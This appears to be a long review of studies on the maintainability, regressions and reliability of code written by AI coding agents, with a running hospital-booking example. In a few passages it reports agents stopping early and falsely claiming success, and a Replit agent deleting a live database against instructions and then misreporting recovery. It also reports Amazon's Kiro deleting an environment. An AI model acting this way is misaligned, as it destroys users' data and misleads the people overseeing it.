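Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven similar options.

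Human-written code also degrades over time, so Orlanski and colleagues measured up to 30 commits from each of 473 public Python projects, ranging from hobby code to major frameworks.

| | Agents' code | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
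| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference is large, but the comparison somewhat favours the human repositories. The researchers based some of their rules on wasteful patterns they had seen agents produce, so the rules were likely to flag more of the agents' code. A step for an agent is a whole new feature, while a step for a repository is the gap between two sampled commits, which could be a day's work or a year's. Public projects that survive and attract users may also be tidier than the average company's code. Most of the agents' programs did decay over time, and that finding does not depend on the human figures.

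It is less clear how much the decay affects the agents' work. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak correlation with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). Like the complexity metrics that Patel and colleagues tried, it is a poor predictor of agents' failures. The 240-line main function might still be a serious problem for a person who had to change it, but neither experiment had people change the code.

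### Better instructions and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether agents would write better code when instructed to. One set of instructions listed patterns to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks, and another required a plan before any coding. With the list, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But quality still worsened from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate. Of the models they tested, only GPT-5.4 with the list ended with better code than it started with.

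Tidier code did not work better, either. GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints with the list of patterns, down from 14.8%, and the two sets of instructions raised costs by 12% on average. A team that values readable code might still accept these drawbacks, since a program that starts cleaner stays cleaner for a while.

Models released since May 2026 have barely improved on the strict score. Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders, maintains the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra led it in November 2026 with 16.3%, passing 32 of the 196 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 13.3% at $7.91 a checkpoint, about five times the cost of GPT-5.5. The newer models do get more of the main functions right, and Opus 5.5 scored 74.0% on the behaviour that the specification spells out.

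Their erosion scores range from 0.47 to 0.79, still well above the human repositories' average of 0.34. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at its highest effort setting was 0.16, below the human average. The verbosity figures may not be reliable, though, because the leaderboard lists a share of wasteful lines for each model that is far higher than its verbosity score, which should be impossible under the leaderboard's own definitions.

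### Mistakes that nobody points out

A low score could come from a few difficult checkpoints, since a mistake in an early one keeps counting against the agent later. Cuadron and Gupta designed their benchmark to separate the difficulty of each request from the damage done by earlier mistakes. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request, and decides when to submit its work. Hidden tests then check the result, but the agent isn't shown the outcome, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

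Across ten models, the final program passed every test in 51% of attempts on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%. Only 39% of attempts completed all 20 requests without breaking something that had worked. An agent that completes each request 95% of the time will complete 20 in a row about 36% of the time, even if no failure makes the next one more likely.

Failing one request makes an agent more likely to fail later ones. GPT-6 Astra completed 94% of requests when the code it was building on was not broken, 89% when one earlier request had failed, and 69% when three or more had. Part of this drop is because difficult requests tend to come together. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' correct code instead of its own broken code.

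The mistake in the reminder loop would spread this way. When a patient moves an appointment, the mark showing that a reminder was sent stays on it, so the patient never gets a second text. Suppose the next request is for a list of patients who have not had a reminder, so that staff can phone them. An agent would naturally build the list from the mark. The list would then leave out the patients who most need a call, and both features would need repair.

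Agents were poor at catching such mistakes. Their own tests barely lowered the chance of a wrong submission. Cuadron and Gupta also had the ten models review finished work, pairing each wrong solution with a correct one to the same request by the same model. The reviews were correct 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Seven of the models accepted at least 77% of the wrong solutions, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These reviewers had less information than a team's review tool might have, but the result suggests that it is risky for companies to have agents approve agents' code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another benchmark in which agents build on their own work for five to 15 steps, found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success.

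When the researchers told agents only that a submission had failed, and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of chains that ended with a working program rose from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. One message naming the failed test worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. However, the repairs also led agents to break a previously passing test in 3% to 9% more of the chains.

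### Regressions in real projects

A familiar danger of maintenance is a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted regressions in projects that people had written. It used 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents had to modify the older version to pass the newer version's tests.

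The work proceeds in up to 20 rounds. One agent, the architect, reads the failed tests and writes down at most five requirements. A second, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. Chen and colleagues score each round by how much of the distance to the newer version the agents have covered. If the old code passes 80 of the tests and the newer code passes 100, reaching 90 scores 0.5. Breaking working code gives a negative score, so falling to 60 scores −0.25. If a_i is the score after round i of N, the overall result is a weighted average:

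EvoScore = (γ·a_1 + γ²·a_2 + … + γᴺ·a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. An agent that takes on technical debt (shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder) should then score worse than one that starts slowly with a better design.

Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. For 12 of the models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, perhaps because the easy requirements came first. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026.

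These figures probably understate how well agents perform in normal use. Chen and colleagues did not let either agent run the tests, whereas a developer's agent would normally run them after every change and could repair much of what it broke. They also did not count how often the projects' own developers had broken a test over the same months. But Cuadron and Gupta's agents could run tests, and at least one regression still occurred in 23% to 43% of their attempts.

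In successful solutions, all 20 models changed fewer lines than the developers. Most followed formatting and naming conventions better than the developers, but all did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. The smaller changes differ from the long-winded code that Orlanski and colleagues found, probably because these agents were editing projects with an existing structure, while Orlanski's agents had to invent one.

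### Hidden tests, invented tasks and old models

An agent can fail a hidden test because it didn't guess what the test was meant to check. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately left some unusual cases for agents to work out, which may be one reason their strict scores are so low. Cuadron and Gupta were more careful. They had models attempt each request starting from the developers' code, and where the attempts failed, they looked for behaviour that the tests required but the request didn't mention. However, a language model wrote the requests and other models checked them. Hidden tests are realistic in that users also have expectations they never write down. But the agents in these benchmarks couldn't ask anyone about those expectations, as a developer at the hospital could ask a receptionist what should happen when a patient has no mobile number.

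The agents' results also can't be compared with human results, because no group of developers worked through the same 196 checkpoints or 20-request chains from the same specifications, without seeing any tests or remembering the previous step. Developers might well fail many of them too.

Orlanski and colleagues invented their tasks, which let them leave the design to the agent, but no real users ever asked for those features. Patel and colleagues used real projects, but the first agent only had to refill existing functions from a detailed description, so it made few design decisions that could cause trouble later. Their experiment may understate how much harder it is to build on agents' code. The benchmarks that follow real histories use code that models may have seen in training. Three of the Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of the sampled changes almost word for word, though Cuadron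 and Gupta found no sign that this helped the models complete more chains.

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer current, which matters more for some findings than for others. All four models that Patel and colleagues tested have successors, so the gap they found between human and agent code may already be smaller. The share of Cuadron and Gupta's chains that ended with a working program rose from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 67% for Opus 5.5, released in September. But strict scores on Orlanski and colleagues' problems hardly changed over a similar period. Agents seem to be improving faster at making a series of well-specified changes than at handling cases that a specification leaves open.

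The experiments with agents also measured only whether another agent could make the next change, and a person might find the same code easier or harder to change. Patel and colleagues considered having developers extend the agents' code but decided they could not recruit enough of them. For now, the best evidence on people comes from studies of 2024 assistants and, less directly, from how much AI-written code developers later rewrite or revert in real repositories.

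## Churn, complexity and reverts in real repositories

Benchmarks stop after about 20 requests, but public projects record every change made by people and agents. Researchers studying these records have found that projects that adopt AI coding tools grow more complex and collect more warnings from code-checking software. Yet by most counts, developers are no quicker to rewrite or undo an agent's change than a person's. These findings can both be true because a project that merges many more changes of ordinary quality still ends up with more code to maintain.

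### What the records show and leave out

Suppose the hospital's developers merge a 100-line reminder feature. The version-control history shows churn if a colleague rewrites 15 of those lines the following week, or a revert if the team undoes the whole change. Researchers can also run tools on monthly snapshots of the code to measure whether duplication or complexity has grown.

The history rarely shows why code was changed or left alone. The colleague may have been fixing a mistake or adding a way for patients to cancel by text. Lines that nobody touches may be correct, or they may belong to a feature nobody uses.

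It also doesn't reliably show who wrote the code. Agents often leave traces, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a commit. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used such traces to estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. But users can switch the traces off, and autocomplete leaves none, so the "human" code in these studies almost certainly includes some that AI helped write.

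The most serious problem is that developers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they hand over routine work and keep the awkward jobs, the agent's code will look durable whether or not the agent is good.

Much of the worry about churn goes back to GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work and so gains when managers worry about code quality. GitClear analysed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that, as AI assistants spread, developers reverted or updated a growing share of lines within two weeks of writing them. Its reports also describe more duplicated code after Copilot's release. Robbes and colleagues point out that GitClear had no record of which code came from AI, so anything else that changed in those years could have caused the rise in churn. They also cite a study that looked for explicit traces of AI use and found no significant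 change in churn after projects adopted it.

### Projects before and after adopting AI

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, dated adoption more precisely. They found 806 GitHub projects whose developers had saved a Cursor settings file in the repository, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and treated the first such file as the moment of adoption. For comparison, they picked 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had grown or shrunk in similar ways. They used the projects without Cursor in a given month to estimate how each adopter would have developed without it, and compared that estimate with what happened.

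They measured quality with SonarQube, a tool that scans code without running it. It warns about likely bugs, security weaknesses and code that will be hard to maintain. It also scores complexity, based on how hard the code is to follow because of its branches and nesting.

The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the increase in commits fell to 14.5%, and after that there was no significant gain. Warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months that He and colleagues followed.

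*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the same method to agents that open their own pull requests, with data up to November 2025. It separates 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. The table gives the average change after adoption in both studies, and "unclear" marks an estimate that could plausibly be zero.

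| Measure | Adopted Cursor | Adopted an agent first | Adopted an agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (unclear) | +36% | +3% (unclear) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (unclear) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (unclear) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplication | +7% (unclear) | +8% (unclear) | −1% (unclear) |

Complexity rose in every group, including the one that got no faster. Duplication, which GitClear emphasised, did not clearly rise in any of them.

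The complexity figures are totals for the whole codebase, which usually rise as a program grows. When He and colleagues modelled how size, speed and quality affect one another from month to month, growth in the codebase explained most of the change. After accounting for that growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. The paper's discussion section gives the overall rise in complexity as 25%, which conflicts with the 42% in its results.

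He and colleagues suggest that the accumulated debt slows projects down. In their model, more complexity and more warnings are associated with fewer lines added the following month. But by their calculation, complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor, and neither rose nearly that much. He and colleagues also think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. Output stayed higher in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits that explanation. Warnings and complexity also rose more in those months.

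Half of the 806 projects had three contributors or fewer, and half had 51 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or fewer. Nearly half also showed signs of another AI tool, and the comparison projects may have too, so He and colleagues compared Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with programming by hand. The result for projects that moved from an AI editor to an agent is weaker still, because it rests on 73 comparison projects and the switching projects' code was already unusually complex two months before the switch.

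### What happens to individual changes

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed individual changes instead of whole projects. The data cover 37,623 pull requests that five agents and people opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars. Kraishan tracked the 26,283 that developers merged and that had a full record for the next 90 days.

| Author | Median lines changed per pull request | Reverted within 90 days |
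|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex's and Devin's revert rates differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. Compared with human-written changes, developers reverted Codex's about half as often and Devin's somewhat more often.

No agent had higher churn per changed line than people did. Kraishan counted the later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most, and divided by the number of lines the pull request had changed:

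churn = 100 × later commits to the file within 90 days / lines changed

The median churn was 5.3 for people and 0.5 for Claude Code, but the formula divides by the size of the change, so larger changes score lower. If developers return to a file three times after merging a change, a 52-line change (the human median) scores 100 × 3/52, or 5.8, while a 495-line change (Claude Code's median) scores 0.6. That difference is about as large as the one Kraishan measured, so Claude Code's low churn may mostly reflect the size of its pull requests. In the raw count, Claude Code's files received only slightly fewer later commits than people's. Copilot's result is more reliable because its files received fewer later commits even in the raw count.

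The revert figures are also rough. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the same file. This misses code that a developer rewrites without mentioning a revert, and it may count reverts of somebody else's change, which could be why the human rate is as high as 11.5%. The human and agent samples also aren't closely matched. The human changes come from 810 projects where agents worked too, but about 70% of the agents' pull requests come from other projects with no human sample. Codex's rate could be low partly because of the projects people use it on.

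*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared code written by AI agents and by people within the same projects. It tracked each line added by 2,794 merged pull requests across 215 projects until a later commit changed or deleted the line or 2025 ended. Copied libraries and machine-generated files were excluded. At any given moment, developers were about 17% less likely to change or delete an agent's line than a person's. The difference came from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's lines lasted about as long as people's.

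That result depends on giving each pull request equal weight. They illustrate this with an imagined project of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which a colleague reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Developers therefore changed 91% of the human lines but only 1% of the human pull requests. In the real data, one pull request accounts for 42% of all the lines Devin added. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, they found no significant difference between agents and people.

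In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers tested how much such choices affect the outcome by running 88 analyses of the same code. They varied, for example, how they followed a line through later edits and whether renaming a variable counted as a change. Copilot and the other supervised agents did as well as people or better in almost all of the analyses. When each line counted as separate evidence, Devin's code was changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But one commit can alter thousands of lines in a project at once. After the researchers allowed for that, Devin's code was changed sooner in only three of the 22, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

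In the same study, people made 88% of the later changes to agents' code. When an agent changed this code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. Devin typically changed its own code within three days, often while finishing the same task. About one change in four fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the original lines.

### Tracing faults to their source

Counting reverts misses most faults because teams usually repair them instead of undoing the change. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) tried to find the changes that had introduced faults. They took 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people, from the same Python projects and periods. They searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "bug" or "fix", then traced the lines each repair altered back to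 the commit that had last changed them.

The researchers divided each project's use of agents into four periods. In every period, agents' pull requests contained a fault-introducing commit slightly less often than people's did. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was tiny.

In an earlier test of the same tracing software, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a fault, and it missed a third of those that had. For example, if the hospital's developers fixed the reminder loop by changing the booking program, the method would trace the fault to the last edit to that part of the program. If the fix only added a line, the method would flag no commit. If such errors are equally common for agents and people, they would be as likely to hide a real difference as to create a false one.

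The agents also had easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers used them most for documentation, tests and updating dependencies (the outside packages a program relies on), where a change can do little harm to the running program. The result also covers only the agents' changes that reviewers accepted. Reviewers merged about 85% of people's pull requests, while the estimated rate for agents ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code. The result is therefore some evidence that review was working.

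### How developers say debt builds up

Repository records can show that complexity rose, but not how. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them. The code problems respondents reported most often were overly complex implementations (69%), code that was hard to maintain (46%) and duplicated code (43%). The complexity finding matches what He and colleagues measured.

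Their accounts suggest that debt often starts with an incomplete request. Of the respondents, 59% said AI struggled to meet ambiguous requirements. Eleven of the 20 interviewees said it sometimes made assumptions instead of asking. One described an agent that designed subscription levels without asking what each should include. All 20 had seen AI make unrequested changes. One asked for a simple function and received a class with unnecessary file operations, then discarded it and wrote the function again.

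Some of these additions stay in the code because nobody has time to remove them. One developer generated about 65,000 lines in five days and still had not looked at every file after two weeks of review. Another inherited a six-stage approval system in which changing one value meant editing six places. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees later had trouble working out why AI-written code was the way it was, as Naur would have predicted.

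The answers are opinions, and the survey's wording probably encouraged complaints. For each kind of debt, respondents said whether they agreed that AI could cause it, and then ticked problems from a list. Developers also described benefits when asked. Of the 118 who gave an example of AI reducing debt or improving quality, 46 mentioned restructuring old code. The survey therefore can't show whether AI adds more debt than it removes, but it offers a plausible explanation of how a project can become more complex while most of its changes look acceptable individually.

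### Why the findings disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Agarwal, He and their colleagues measured whole projects, while Kraishan, Rahman and colleagues, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared individual changes. If the hospital's developers merge 20 changes a month instead of ten, and each is as good as before, the share of changes reverted will stay the same, but the program will grow twice as fast and there will be more code to maintain.

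The length of follow-up also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that in the first 14 days after merging, developers had changed 8.3% of the lines from supervised agents, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's. Within the same projects, though, agents' lines overall were about as likely to change as people's in those 14 days, and the agents' overall advantage built up only later. A study that stops after three weeks could therefore miss this advantage. One that did stop then concluded that people's lines last longer than any agent's, though it differed in other ways too. Nobody has followed agents' code for much more than a year, and the problems that Orlanski and colleagues saw building up over successive changes might take longer than that to appear in a project with an established design.

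Comparing agents and people inside the same project, as Rahman and colleagues did, partly tests the effect of project type. Most adopters in He and colleagues' data were small projects, whereas Kraishan's projects all had more than 100 stars. When He and colleagues kept only the busiest projects, complexity still rose, but by less. None of these records covers private company code, where reviewers may be stricter. Chen and Stratton saw no increase in bug reports at the firms they studied.

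Researchers can also adjust for the size of a change, but this can alter the result, as it did for Claude Code's churn and for the survival of agents' lines. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents tend to be larger than those by people alone, so researchers who count lines have to decide how much weight to give very large changes.

The effect of the choice of agent is harder to isolate. In Kraishan's data, the revert rates for Codex and Devin differ more from each other than either differs from the rate for people, which makes "AI code" a poor category. But Devin mostly worked in less popular projects in the Python data, and people may give it different tasks. Every pull request in Kraishan's data also dates from before August 2025, and developers now use much stronger models, so a ranking of the five agents from that period is little help in choosing one today.

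None of these records can settle whether agents look good because developers give them easy tasks, since that would require agents and people to do the same work. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study that makes this comparison. Despite its title, the paper is a plan and has no results yet. The researchers will take requests that developers of mature open-source projects completed before 2021, when AI could not have helped much, and restore the code as it stood at the time. Three models will then attempt the same requests without access to the developers' solutions. The researchers will compare the two versions for complexity, duplication and other signs of technical debt, and track the differences across releases. They expect the agents to add more debt. However, the original solutions have been public for years, so the models may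 have seen them in training, which would make the agents look better than they would on new work.

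## Faults and failures in software already in use

Repository records show when developers rewrite code, but not whether faults in it caused harm, such as patients missing appointments. Evidence on failures in live software comes mostly from surveys, data that companies' development systems record automatically, and accounts of individual incidents. Surveys by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, link AI use with less stable releases, and one vendor's data show a sharp rise in bugs and incidents. Chen and Stratton, however, found no rise in reported bugs. This evidence does not establish that AI-written code fails more often than human-written code, but a team that releases many more changes with the same checks will probably have more failures in total.

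### How a fault passes every check

Suppose the hospital's developer asks an agent to let patients cancel by replying to their reminder, without giving further details. The agent writes code that finds the patient with the sender's phone number and cancels that patient's next appointment. But many parents at this hospital give their own number for their children. If Ana and her son Leo both have upcoming appointments and Ana replies to cancel hers, the program might cancel Leo's.

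The receptionists know about shared numbers, but nobody put them in the request. The agent based its tests on the same reading of the request as its code, so every test patient has a separate number and all the tests pass. The reviewer, who has six other changes waiting, reads a clear description, sees the passing tests and approves. After the release the program doesn't crash or record an error, because it is running as written. The hospital finds out when Ana brings Leo to an appointment that no longer exists, and by then another patient may have the slot.

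A developer writing the lookup by hand could make the same mistake, but she would have had a better chance of noticing it because she would have had to decide what to do when the lookup finds two people.

### Tests that use stand-ins

One of the agent's tests might look like this:

```
def test_patient_can_cancel_by_text():
    booking = Mock()
    booking.patient_with_number.return_value = ana
    handle_reply(booking, "07700 900123", "CANCEL")
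    booking.cancel_next.assert_called_once_with(ana)
```

The first line of the test creates a mock, a stand-in for the real booking system. The second makes the stand-in return Ana whenever the program looks up a phone number. The program then handles a reply, and the last line checks that it tried to cancel Ana's next appointment. The test passes, and it would still pass if many of the hospital's patients shared a number, because it never uses the real records. It checks only that the program handles the answer the agent assumed the booking system would give.

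Developers use mocks because a test that used the real booking system would be slow, might cancel real appointments, and would fail whenever the system was down. But a mocked test is reliable only while the stand-in behaves like the real component, and a change to the real component can make them behave differently.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They identified agents' commits by the author and co-author names. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other authors. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer, compared with 26% of the other authors' commits. Other authors also used a wider range of stand-ins. More than half of their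 mock commits included a "fake", a simplified but working version of the real component, which can expose mistakes that a fixed answer cannot. Agents relied almost entirely on the plain mock.

The study did not test whether the mocked tests missed any faults, so it is only a suspicion that they are "over-mocked". It also counted any commit that introduced at least one new mock. Agents' commits tend to be larger, and larger commits are more likely to include a new mock, so the difference of ten percentage points may overstate agents' preference for mocks. Still, the number of tests an agent writes, or the share of lines they run, is a poor guide to how well they check the code. Hora and Robbes suggest that teams write their rules on mocking into the instruction files that agents read. For the cancellation feature, the most useful rule would be to run at least one test against a copy of the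 real booking system with realistic records.

### Failure rate and recovery time

Companies usually judge reliability by two measures. The change failure rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention, such as an urgent repair or a rollback to the previous version. If the hospital makes 40 releases in a quarter and two need such intervention, its rate is 5%. The recovery time is how long it takes to recover from a failed release.

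Both measures suit failures that people notice quickly. The cancellation fault might not count as a failed release, because nobody would have intervened for weeks. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) adds a rework rate, the share of releases that are unplanned and happen because of an incident in live software. This rate would include the eventual repair. A rollback would stop the program cancelling the wrong appointments, but it would not restore Leo's appointment.

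DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025, 90% of whom used AI at work. It scored each person's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it. Among people in similar circumstances, those with higher scores reported better code and faster delivery, but also more instability, which DORA measures by change failure rate and rework rate.

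In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less delivery throughput and 7.2% more instability. A year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA had changed how it measured adoption, so comparing the two surveys cannot show whether the link with instability had weakened. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that throughput could be expected to improve first, since teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

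People may have reported both better code and more failed releases because releases got bigger. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a release containing five changes fails about 4.9% of the time and one containing ten fails about 9.6% of the time, even though the individual changes are no worse. DORA's earlier research had found that reliable teams made small releases often. But its surveys record opinions at one point in time, so they can't determine whether AI caused the instability. Teams already under pressure to ship quickly might both use more AI and break more releases. DORA is part of Google, which sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to find the problem.

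DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm where people used more AI. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. Some managers argue that instability matters less if AI also speeds up repairs, but this finding does not support that argument.

A later DORA publication, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools, not a new survey. It predicts a temporary dip in productivity and stability while developers learn the tools and teams adapt their testing and approvals. According to InfoQ (2026), the sample calculation assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. Because the number of releases also grows, a team that went from 100 releases a quarter to 200 would go from five failed releases to 12.

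### Bugs and incidents in company data

Faros AI, whose 2025 figures on review delays came up earlier, collects data from the systems its customers use to write code, track tasks and log incidents. It sells analysis of this data to managers who want to know how AI is affecting their teams, so it benefits from alarming findings. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The table lists the changes Faros associates with high AI use, including some it published separately from the report.

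| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +34% |
| Epics (large pieces of work) completed per developer | +66% |
| Size of pull requests | +51% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

A year earlier, the rise in bugs per developer was only 9%, according to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. The group of customers had changed in the meantime, but agents that write whole changes had also become common.

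Whether the code got worse depends on how output is measured. Developers had 54% more bugs but also finished 34% more tasks, so bugs per task rose by about 15%. Bugs per epic fell by about 7%. Pull requests contained 29% more bugs but were 51% larger, so bugs per line may have fallen. These calculations are rough, because each average may cover different teams. They are compatible with developers producing much more code of roughly the same quality. Users are still affected by the total number of bugs, which rose.

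The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by 58%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But the two rows on bugs imply that each developer merged about 20% more pull requests. Faros may have averaged each team's ratio, in which case a few teams with very few pull requests could have pushed the average up. The monthly figure is probably the better guide to what users noticed.

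Chen and Stratton found no such rise in reported bugs, and their study is the better evidence of AI's effect because it had a comparison group. Differences in code review may explain the conflicting results. Chen and Stratton's firms seem to have moved labour into reviewing, whereas Faros found that teams merged 31% more pull requests without any review.

Some newer data suggest that teams are adapting. CircleCI sells continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests a program after each change. In February, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) reported from more than 28 million runs of such checks that average throughput had jumped 59%, with almost all of the gain going to the top teams. By August, success rates on the main copy of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing it sooner when it broke.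 *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), adds that most teams were still not delivering faster. A failed check is a fault caught before release, so these figures measure how well the code fits together, not how often it fails in use. But they are a reason to treat any failure rate from early 2026 as provisional.

### Incidents and the rules that followed

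In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building a business application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It also incorrectly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating the agent's development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

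Amazon disputes the cause of its best-known failure linked to an AI coding agent, a December 2025 interruption in one region to Cost Explorer, a tool that its cloud customers use to examine their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and the agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had set the access permissions too broadly, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

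Both explanations of the Amazon case can be true. The agent took the destructive step, and a person had given it permission to do so. An incident like this is good evidence that a chain of events is possible and that a safeguard was missing, which is enough to justify adding the safeguard. It is not evidence of how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the thousands of changes that agents made without trouble on the same day, and journalists are more likely to report an outage if it involved AI. It also doesn't show that a person would have done better. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, deleted part of a live database by hand, and the company lost about six hours of its users' data.

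A company can change its rules before it has an outage. Spotify's monthly count of merged code changes more than doubled as its developers took up AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company then reviewed its controls and changed its testing, monitoring of live systems and capacity to roll changes back. Testing might have caught the hospital's cancellation fault before release if the test data had included families. Monitoring could also have helped, for example with an alert when patients arrived for appointments that the system had marked as cancelled.

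### Security flaws in AI-written code

Ordinary tests are even worse at finding security flaws, because code with a flaw usually works normally until someone attacks it. Suppose the hospital adds a web page where receptionists read patients' replies. If the page displays each reply exactly as it arrived, an attacker can send a text containing code that runs in the receptionist's browser, which is called cross-site scripting. A test that sends "CANCEL" and checks that the word appears on the page would still pass.

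For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells security checks for software, gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks that could each be completed safely or unsafely. The models chose an unsafe version 45% of the time, and 86% of the time on tasks that invited cross-site scripting. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was not noticeably safer. BaxBench, a benchmark by Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), tested complete server programs written by models by attacking them. The researchers could exploit around half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly.

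These rates apply to tasks chosen because they are easy to get wrong, so they do not mean that 45% of all AI-written code is unsafe. Neither test had developers do the same tasks for comparison. Programmers have written cross-site scripting flaws for decades, and the models presumably learned them from that code. In most of Veracode's tasks the models had no instruction to consider security and no tool to check their work, whereas a current agent can run a security scanner and fix the flaws it finds. Both tests also predate the models that developers now use. The tests are good evidence that models got better at writing working code up to mid-2025 without getting much better at writing secure code, but they are a poor guide to the rate of flaws in late 2026.

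Scans of real projects are more recent, but the rise in warnings that He, Agarwal and their colleagues found covers both security weaknesses and code that is merely hard to maintain.

### Finding faults that were already there

AI also finds flaws that people left in software long ago. Michels and colleagues describe a talk given in early 2026 by Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg had closed curl's six-year-old reward scheme for reporting flaws because worthless AI-written reports were taking up the maintainers' time. But he said that skilled people using AI to analyse code were finding deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had found.

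Fixing such a flaw makes a program safer, but a count of reported flaws would make it look less reliable, even though the flaw had been there all along. Attackers can also use AI to look for old flaws. Michels and colleagues note that Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos to about 50 organisations because it could find and exploit vulnerabilities. This makes it more dangerous for the hospital to leave an old, rarely updated system alone, whoever wrote it.

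### Whether AI-built software fails more often

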